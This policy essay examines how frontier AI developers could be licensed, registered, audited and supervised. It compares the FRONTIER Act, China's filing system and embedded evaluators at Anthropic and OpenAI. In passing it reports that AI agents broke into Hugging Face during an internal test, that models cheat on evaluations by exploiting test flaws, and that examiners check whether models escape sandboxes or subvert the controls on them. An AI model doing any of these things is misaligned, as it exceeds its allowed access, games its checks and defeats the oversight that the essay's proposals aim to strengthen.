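Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the US airwaves, from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he says a licence excludes those who don't hold one and sets expectations for how holders behave. England, for example, began licensing alehouses in 1552 to control disorder in them.

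Several other arrangements resemble a licence:

| Arrangement | What the regulator decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Nothing; the developer files its details and goes ahead | New York's register of frontier developers |
| Certification | Whether a product or firm meets a published standard | Devices that emit radio signals |
| Product approval | Whether one product may go on sale | A new medicine |
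| Licence | Whether someone may carry out an activity, and on what terms | Operating a nuclear reactor |
| Charter | Whether a firm may be in that line of business at all | A bank |

New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI safety, has required developers to register since November 2026.

Compulsory certification keeps uncertified products off the market, much as licensing keeps unlicensed people out of a profession. Wheeler gives the example of Tickle Me Elmo, a toy that had to meet FCC criteria because its electronics gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC checked the signal and left the rest of the design to the manufacturer. Approval of a medicine likewise covers one product and is little evidence of the quality of the maker's next one. A bank charter, by contrast, covers the whole business, so a firm that loses it can no longer be a bank.

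If the regulator does nothing, a developer that needs a licence has to wait, but under a rule that gives the regulator a fixed period to object, the developer can go ahead once the period ends. Suppose ten models arrive in a quarter and the regulator has staff to examine six. A licence requirement would hold up the other four, which may be safe, while the objection rule would allow them to be released unexamined.

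A regulator can attach conditions to a licence, such as allowing a developer to use a model for research but requiring it to keep the model off the open internet. It can also set an expiry date. The developer must then show again that it deserves a licence, with whatever models it is running by then, whereas the regulator would have to find grounds to withdraw an open-ended licence. With developers releasing models as fast as Google did this autumn, a five-year licence would soon cover models that nobody foresaw when it was granted.

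But renewal can become a formality. Wheeler recalls that broadcasting licences originally came with expectations about diversity, competition and fairness, which the industry gradually persuaded the government to weaken or drop.

### What a licence can cover

A regulator could license a company, a training run, a release or the internal use of a model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) focuses on licensing three activities: training a model, releasing its weights (the numbers produced by training, which let others run the model themselves) and offering access to it through a software interface. The United States also licenses nuclear reactors in stages, requiring a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it.

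A training licence stops a dangerous project earliest, but the regulator has only a plan to judge. A release licence lets the regulator test a finished model, but it would have come too late to prevent the July break-in at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. A licence for internal use comes after training, when the model can be tested, but before the developer gives it tools or puts it to work. The first tests would still need a secure environment to prevent a similar break-in.

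*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, sets out several licences. Developers would need one to train a model using more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations), and would have to submit plans for reducing risks and shutting the model down. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need another licence, which would be granted automatically if the application were similar to existing ones.

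Data centres would need a licence if they could perform more than 10^17 operations per second. A centre running at that speed would take a little over three years to perform 10^25 operations. A developer that wanted to finish in a month would need nearly forty centres of that size. The low limit therefore makes it harder to avoid the training licence by spreading a run over many small sites.

### Who wants licences in 2026

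In 2023 the best-known advocate of licensing was Sam Altman of OpenAI, who asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar case. Congress did not act on either request.

The strictest current proposal is the Sanders and Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability. Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems once the pause ended. The bill would require product approval rather than the federal charter that some other Democrats want, but a court could also dissolve a company that broke the law, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent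 AI* (2026).

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, includes an outline for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, developers would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block any it considered unsafe. This would amount to a licence only if developers had to wait for a decision before proceeding.

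The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* calls for Anthropic and OpenAI to delay selling shares to the public until a licensing system exists. It argues that limited liability makes sense only if someone can compensate the victims afterwards, and that the state has to act before an existential catastrophe because nobody could compensate the victims of one. This extreme case of the judgment-proof problem is a good reason to regulate in advance, but it does not show that a licence would work better than compulsory standards. A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate in September for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, but not for licences.

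### Should the rules follow the company or the model?

A licensing law needs a test of who has to apply. Most proposals have based this test on the computing power used to train a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) would base it on a feature of the company instead. Its sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

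Training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better when given more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding, although it had almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 training operations. A licensing trigger based on dangerous behaviour would track risk more directly, but it would give developers a reason not to look for such behaviour.

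Some dangers also come from outside any single model. An employee might steal an important algorithm, or a company might quietly abolish an internal safety check. A hundred small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks. A medicine does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail.

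Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit, but courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one. The second, more serious objection is that if dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models, a rule for big spenders will miss many of the people who could do harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

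Spending is a proxy too, because it shows that a company is trying to build powerful models, but an efficient developer may build one for less, and accountants can disagree about what counts as research. Even so, a company's spending is easier to check than the computing used for each of its models, and it changes more slowly. It therefore seems better to license companies than individual models, though a regulator would still have to examine individual models to decide what a licence allowed.

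### The FRONTIER Act registers developers and licenses their verifiers

The leading federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines the two triggers by starting with the model and then adding duties based on the company's size. Both of its financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
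| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

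Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. In June, an earlier and broader draft required licensed auditors for the most advanced developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The bill's threshold of $5 billion over three years averages about $1.7 billion a year, more than three times the draft's threshold.

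The registration clause requires a large developer to have a current disclosure statement and pay a fee before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Registration differs from a licence because the clause gives the official in charge no ground for refusing a complete statement. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is about 1% of what a company at the bottom of the large-developer tier spends on AI in an average year. A court could also order the developer to comply.

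The bill gives the government more control over who may inspect OpenAI than over whether OpenAI may train a model. The independent verifiers, private bodies that would assess the largest developers, do need a licence. An applicant must prove that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for its assessments. The official can refuse an inadequate plan, and must revoke the licence if the verifier later stops being independent.

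According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless renewed. These expiry dates protect the developer, because the government has to make its case again to extend the restriction.

The bill would also override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the summary names New York's RAISE Act as a target. The summary does not list registration among the subjects that states would be barred from regulating, so it is unclear whether the bill would override New York's register. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

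### China's filing system

China has run a permission system for generative AI since August 2023. A company must complete a security assessment and file its service with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, write that companies file the algorithm with the national internet regulator and the generative service with the regulator's provincial office.

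Companies have to pass tests as part of "filing", not just submit a notice. Under a 2024 technical standard, a provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 of these questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer.

By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). Another 955 applications, which use models already on file, had completed a lighter local registration. At the end of February, Digital Policy Alert gave the totals as 796 and 481, so in eight months filings grew by more than half and local registrations almost doubled. These figures count services and applications, and one company or model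 may account for several. They also leave out refusals, which would be a better sign of how strict the review is.

The authorities pursue companies that skip the process. A 2025 campaign targeted unfiled models, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. The first phase of a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules in various ways, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Foreign companies also comply. 天极网's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* lists Apple Intelligence among seven phone services in a July announcement of completed filings.

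China shows that a state can require permission for AI services on a large scale without halting the industry. It is weaker evidence that licensing prevents catastrophes. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and much of the testing concerns what a model says. A model could pass these tests and still be able to break into another company's computers.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations in its main training run and 0.8 × 10^25 in later training. The total is 9.8 × 10^25, just below the FRONTIER Act's limit of 10^26. If another model used 0.5 × 10^25 operations to generate the training data, counting them would bring the total to 10.3 × 10^25, just above the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to count these operations, and the bill's definition does not mention generated data.

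The two models are equally dangerous either way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds create sharp boundaries. It gives the European Union's threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations, so this model would be well above the EU threshold but below the US one.

One option in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) is a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest one at the time. This keeps the number of regulated models small, but dangerous models can lose coverage as larger ones appear. A model trained with 10^26 operations that can help someone make a weapon would no longer be covered after a rival trained one a hundred times larger, even though it could still help make the weapon. The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem because officials can raise its thresholds but not lower them. If better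 methods made a model trained with 10^25 operations as capable as the 10^26 model, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

A developer that spends $3 billion over three years could divide the work among four subsidiaries, each spending $750 million and staying below the $1 billion threshold. The FRONTIER Act adds affiliates' spending together, so the split would not avoid the threshold. However, the Act's definition of an affiliate needs amending. It describes control "through an intermediary" but does not mention direct control, so a developer could argue that it excludes a subsidiary the parent owns outright. Spending by independent partners is harder to include. If a cloud company supplies a developer with computing power in return for a share of future sales, neither controls the other, and their spending is counted separately.

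Suppose a company releases the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a start-up adapts it with another 10^22, or one part in 20,000 of the original. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training as well as the modification, so the result is a frontier model, and the start-up is arguably a frontier developer that must publish reports. A company-based rule would not cover the start-up, even if its changes removed the model's safeguards.

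In China, a company that only connects its application to a filed model registers locally, while adapted models can go through the full filing. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* reports a count of 201 filed models, 109 of which were adaptations of models already on file. These rules work for services that have to reach the public, but they would not stop someone from modifying a model in private.

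The original release is therefore the last point at which a model can be firmly controlled. China has begun to supervise these releases too, for reasons of trade and security. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered open releases and overseas licensing with the authorities in October, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

A licence for releases doesn't cover a model that its developer uses only internally, and China's system covers only services to the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, large developers would normally summarise the catastrophic risks of internal use every three months, and verifiers would examine those risks at the largest companies.

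Both upper tiers require revenue. A laboratory with $20 billion from investors and almost no sales would stay in the lowest tier, however much it spent on training. It would have to report a serious incident, but it would not need to register, follow a safety framework or hire an auditor. A developer that hoped to build a very powerful model before selling anything would be in this position. Congress could close the gap by letting either revenue or spending qualify a developer for the upper tiers.

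### Would licensing be practical?

Wheeler thinks licensing would not prevent unlicensed AI, because people can download open models and change them for free. He expects "pirate AI" to resemble the pirate radio stations that the FCC hunts with direction-finding vans. The FCC shut down one station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic.

AI is in one respect harder to police than broadcasting, because a pirate station can be detected from its signal, while a model can run undetected on a private computer. This is mainly an objection to licensing everybody, since nobody can train a frontier model at home. With the controls on chips that Belfield proposes, licensing could cover the few companies at the frontier, while other laws dealt with what people do with weaker models. This arrangement would become less useful as weaker models became more dangerous.

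### Would it keep new competitors out?

Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year to obtain and keep. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion a year, but 40% for one that brings in $50 million. The larger company might well welcome the rule because it burdens smaller competitors far more.

Comparing the cost of regulation with revenue overstates the burden on a start-up funded by investment. A company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's middle tier has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, or about $333 million a year. A cost of $20 million a year would add 6% to that, which is a burden but probably not a fatal one, and companies below the tier would avoid it. However, the cut-off means that a developer that has spent $990 million could face $20 million a year in new costs for spending another $10 million. Duties that increased gradually would avoid this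 jump.

Waiting for approval is also expensive. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports on filing times for companies in Beijing. During a two-month wait, a start-up that spends $10 million a month would use up $20 million, while an established rival could keep selling its existing models. A deadline for the regulator would therefore help new companies more than a lower fee.

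Wheeler's evidence comes from the airwaves, where he saw licences enrich their holders and turn them into near-monopolies. The comparison only partly fits AI, because a broadcasting licence has to keep other stations off the same frequency in the same place, while a safety regulator can license every applicant that passes. China's 1,245 filings show that requiring permission need not limit it to a few holders, although most of those services are much cheaper to build than a frontier model.

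### Would it survive the First Amendment?

American courts are very suspicious of rules that require government permission to publish. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption software, because programmers use source code to express ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the question stayed open. A developer could argue that the same protection covers a model's weights or its answers.

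*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that approval rules would be constitutional even if the First Amendment protects language models, because the procedure gives developers enough legal safeguards. Those safeguards would have to be strong, because in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. Ordinary licensing systems put that burden on the applicant.

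The argument is stronger for some permissions than for others. A rule about securing a training run or connecting a model to the internet regulates conduct. A ban on publishing weights is closer to the encryption case, and a Chinese-style test of a model's political answers would almost certainly fail in court.

Vague licensing criteria would also be open to legal challenge. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a mayor decide where newspapers could put their vending racks, because it set no real limits on his discretion. A statute directing officials to license "safe" models would invite the same challenge, at least where it restricted publication. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest experts could easily disagree. To refuse a licence and win in court,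 a regulator would need tests that gave similar results whoever ran them.

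## Evaluating developers on comparable terms

A regulator that refuses a licence has to give reasons, but the developer holds most of the evidence. Outsiders can examine that evidence in four ways, each suited to a different question.

| Examination | Question it answers | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model test | What does this model do under set conditions? | The model, the software around it and enough computing power |
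| Compliance audit | Does the developer follow its own rules? | The rules, internal records and staff |
| Adequacy judgment | Are those rules good enough? | Unredacted risk assessments and the evidence behind them |
| Supervision | What is the developer doing now, and should it change course? | Continuing access to documents, meetings and staff, with legal power to act |

### What each examination can establish

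Suppose a developer promises that its staff will review every alarm from its monitoring software within 24 hours. A model test might show whether the model tries to escape from a sealed environment, but not whether staff review the alarms. An auditor checks 200 alarms, finds that staff reviewed 196 of them on time, and reports 98% compliance. An expert judging whether the promise is adequate notices that the software monitors only half of the company's agents, so the developer could keep its promise and still miss problems with the other half. A supervisor learns at a planning meeting that a team will connect an unmonitored agent to the internet next week, and can delay the connection.

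Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is an evaluator that wants deeper access, but release licences have the same timing problem.

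A compliance audit examines how a company works, but judges it against the developer's own promises. A developer that promises to review alarms within 24 hours and takes 30 will fail, while one that promises a week and takes six days will pass, despite taking almost five times as long. Audits alone therefore reward modest promises. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds another gap in OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law. The yearly audit would not check whether a developer's public report was complete or whether its redactions were justified. Khan suggests that developers also file an unredacted version with a regulator, and that someone rule on disputed redactions.

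Reviewers judging whether a company's precautions are adequate need the unredacted version from the start. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR the full report and other material, so METR could assess both the company's argument and what the public version left out. Two competent reviewers may well disagree on whether a company's precautions are good enough, even though they will usually agree on whether staff met a 24-hour deadline.

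The FRONTIER Act would use both kinds of examination, with yearly audits to check compliance and licensed verifiers to judge adequacy. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the verifiers could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary for a possible emergency order.

### Supervision

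Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as public officials' power to gather private information outside any formal investigation, combined with discretion over how to act on it. The model comes from banking, where supervisors read internal documents, interview staff at every level and look at new products before customers do.

In Wills's version for AI, the law would allow certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, only if the developer submitted to supervision. Officials would start with regular reports from the developer and could then ask for more, or sit in on meetings. If they saw a problem, they could offer informal advice, require a change, delay a launch or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. A developer that was open with them could expect lighter treatment.

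This gives officials a great deal of power, and Wills does not recommend it for every industry. In the longer article *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he argues for supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, the goal outweighs the dangers of official discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The last is the most doubtful, because supervisors would have to understand the work of engineers who earn far more than they do. Wills recognises that these officials may come to defer too much to the industry.

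There is some experimental evidence that discretion is useful. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen factories, which then complied only slightly more. Inspectors who could choose where to go found more of the worst polluters, and the economists estimate that their visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

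Gujarat's inspectors already had a good idea of which factories were dirty. A new AI supervisor would start without that knowledge. With about five leading developers, it would hardly need to choose which company to visit, but it would have to choose which training runs and teams to examine within each one, and it would need time on site to learn which deserved attention.

### What evaluators inside the companies can see

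Several private groups are starting to work on site as embedded evaluators, outsiders who follow a developer's models as it develops them. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September. Altman then promised that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

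In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-level access to a team from METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

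OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce will study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect faults such as deception. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so its work is closer to consultancy than to public oversight.

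The table compares the terms for three of these teams. Apollo's publication terms come from Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce's terms come from its own *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
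| Access | Similar to internal risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions |
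| Main restriction | METR can challenge redactions in public but can't reveal what they hide | Apollo can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

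The restriction on publishing what staff tell Apollo could matter a great deal. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week. If the records don't show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can't publish it. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. Each refusal will attract questions if refusals are rare, but readers will learn little from them if they are common.

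The ban on publishing results about internal models is more serious, because the July break-in started with agents in an internal test. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority at OpenAI will see them, but the public and other developers will not.

These evaluators see some of what a supervisor would see but have none of a supervisor's powers. Even the METR team at Anthropic can only publish its findings and hope that someone acts on them.

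### Who chooses and pays the examiner

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which will work through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation but says pooled or government funding would be better.

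The two companies also have a joint business group, formed under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody should embed in a laboratory if they have other significant business with it. If a harsh report damaged the partnership, Accenture could lose far more than its evaluation fee.

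An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the developer it evaluates. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant each further request for access. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may find it harder to get access again.

METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research described this pressure after investigating the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, as recounted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They had planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received more complete transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their decisions about drafting and redaction. If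 careful nonprofits feel this pressure, a firm that depends on the developer for its income will probably feel it more.

### The experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan had earlier tested what happens when an inspected company no longer chooses and pays its inspector. Gujarat required certain factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes how the economists changed this system for two years at 233 factories, selected at random from 473, and left it unchanged at the other 240.

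At the 233 factories:

- the researchers assigned auditors at random;
- a central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee;
- other engineers visited a random sample of factories to repeat the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but the repeated measurements put the true figure at 59%. So of every 100 factories, auditors passed 93, and at least 52 of those were over the limit. Passing the audit was therefore almost no evidence that a factory complied, since a factory that had passed was about 56% likely to be over the limit, compared with 59% for a factory picked at random.

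Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely pollution varied between factories). This modest improvement came entirely from changing how auditors got their work and pay.

The economists made all these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. Some would transfer to AI better than others. A central fund would be easy to copy, since every frontier developer could pay a levy that did not depend on what the examiner found.

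Random assignment would be harder with so few clients. If three verifiers covered five developers, each verifier would often return to a company it had examined before, and might still hope to win other work from it. Frequent rotation would also waste what examiners had learned, since it can take them months to understand how a developer's systems fit together.

Repeat measurements work only where a second person can measure the same thing. An engineer can put another probe in the same chimney, and a second AI examiner can rerun a model test or check another 200 alarms. But if the two examiners disagree about whether a company's precautions are adequate, neither has necessarily been dishonest. Paying examiners for accuracy has the same limitation.

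Because there are few clients, a verifier also has less to lose if it is caught hiding a problem. Suppose each client is worth 50 in future fees, and a damaging report raises the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. Honesty then has an expected cost of 20. A verifier caught hiding the problem loses its licence and all its clients. With ten clients, it would lose 500, so honesty is more profitable if the chance of being caught is above 4%. With one client, it would lose 50, and the chance of being caught would have to be above 40%. If the regulator assigned and paid verifiers, a damaging report would cost them nothing, and even a small chance of being caught would be enough to keep them honest.

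### What this means for the American laws

The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers better access than any embedded evaluator now has, and someone would have the power to act on their findings. But each of the largest developers would "retain" its own verifier, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The bill relies on licensing to keep verifiers independent, and it prohibits material misrepresentations in their reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the market for verifiers and on their independence from the AI industry.

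To find out whether a verifier had missed a particular fault, the government would have to send someone to repeat part of the verifier's work, since a yearly study of the market would not show this. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a new commerce official must write several rules within 180 days, including rules on the licensing and oversight of verifiers. That official could probably include repeat checks in those rules, though assigning verifiers to developers might require Congress to change the bill.

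Congress could also have public officials assess the developers. Khan points out that with roughly five frontier laboratories, a government assessment program could be faster to set up than a private industry, and more independent. Companies could not choose or dismiss a government examiner, although they could still offer its staff better-paid jobs. Judging whether several verifiers competing for clients would do better requires looking at the whole system of regulation.

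Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits, which suit a company's procedures better than its models because new models can come out much more often. Google released four frontier models in about a month this autumn. The state could apply the most practical lesson from Gujarat by having a second team repeat a random part of each audit, which would be cheap with so few developers to cover.

California's scheme for validating auditors comes from two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. The version of SB 813 introduced in 2025 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have had a defence in some lawsuits over harm. Because that defence could be worth far more than the certificate's fee, developers would have had good reason to look for the most lenient certifier, giving certifiers good reason to be lenient.

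The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have received reports of misconduct. Enrolment lets the state know who the auditors are but does not change who hires them. A complaints system needs someone with a reason to complain. In Gujarat, a false report suited both the factory and the auditor, and the people breathing the smoke never saw the report. For AI, the most likely complainants are employees of the developer or the auditor, so the system would depend on how well the law protected them.

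### Why the test conditions have to match

Even an honest examiner can produce a misleading comparison. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, with one set of software around the model and 99.9% with another.

This surrounding software, called a harness, affects how a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes, as OpenAI explains in its guidance on outside evaluations. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's model and treats the score from that harness as the fair comparison. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory of its work.

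Suppose a regulator collects these scores for two models:

| | Developer's own harness | Regulator's standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% |

Model A scores higher if both developers use their own harnesses, but Model B scores higher if both use the regulator's. If developer A submits the result from its own harness and developer B submits the result from the regulator's, A's lead grows to 25 points. On a test of hacking skill, where a high score means danger, each developer would have the opposite incentive and submit its lower score.

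The standard harness is better for comparing developers, but it could badly understate what a model can do. If a licence forbids internet access for any model that scores above 90%, a model whose developer already has software that takes it to 95% should be subject to that limit, even if it scores below 90% on the standard harness. A regulator therefore needs a standard test for comparison and a second test aimed at measuring each model's best performance. In the second, it could give every team the same time, tools and computing budget but let each choose its own methods.

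Scoring rules matter just as much. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. In June, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating (passing by exploiting a flaw in the test). METR did not consider the figures robust.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40% and a horizon shorter than 20 hours. Counting it as success gives 70% and a horizon longer than 20 hours. Leaving those attempts out gives four out of seven, or 57%, which also puts the horizon above 20 hours. When few of the tasks are long enough to challenge a model, the choice of how to count cheating can greatly change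 the estimate.

None of these scoring rules is right for every purpose. A customer wants to know how much work a model can do without cheating, while a safety regulator also wants to know how often it cheats. The regulator therefore has to report cheating separately. It also has to choose the scoring rule before the results are known, because a developer that could choose afterward would pick whichever rule helped it.

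Small tests add random error. If one model solves 70 of 100 tasks and another solves 60, the first may not be better, because two equally good models would by chance differ by at least ten points in about one comparison in seven. A regulator that based a licensing decision on such a gap would have trouble defending it in court.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose, including the system tested, its tools and harness, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. If two developers used different harnesses, these disclosures would show readers that the scores aren't comparable. A common regulator could require both developers to use the same harness. Determining what a clean result can prove about safety is a separate and harder problem, even under perfect test conditions.

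Tests are only part of the comparison. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A regulator could ask every developer to support the same claim and specify how many records the examiner would search. It could then compare companies using evidence closer to their actual conduct than scores on test puzzles.

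METR has shown that one examiner can assess several rival developers in the same way. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

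The exercise was voluntary, and xAI did not take part. It covered only four weeks, ending in mid-March, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A common regulator could require every developer to take part and could repeat the exercise often enough to keep its findings current.

### Keeping rivals' secrets apart

An examiner that compares several developers will learn things about each that the others would want to know. According to Reuters, the companies fear that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion in October included having laboratory employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

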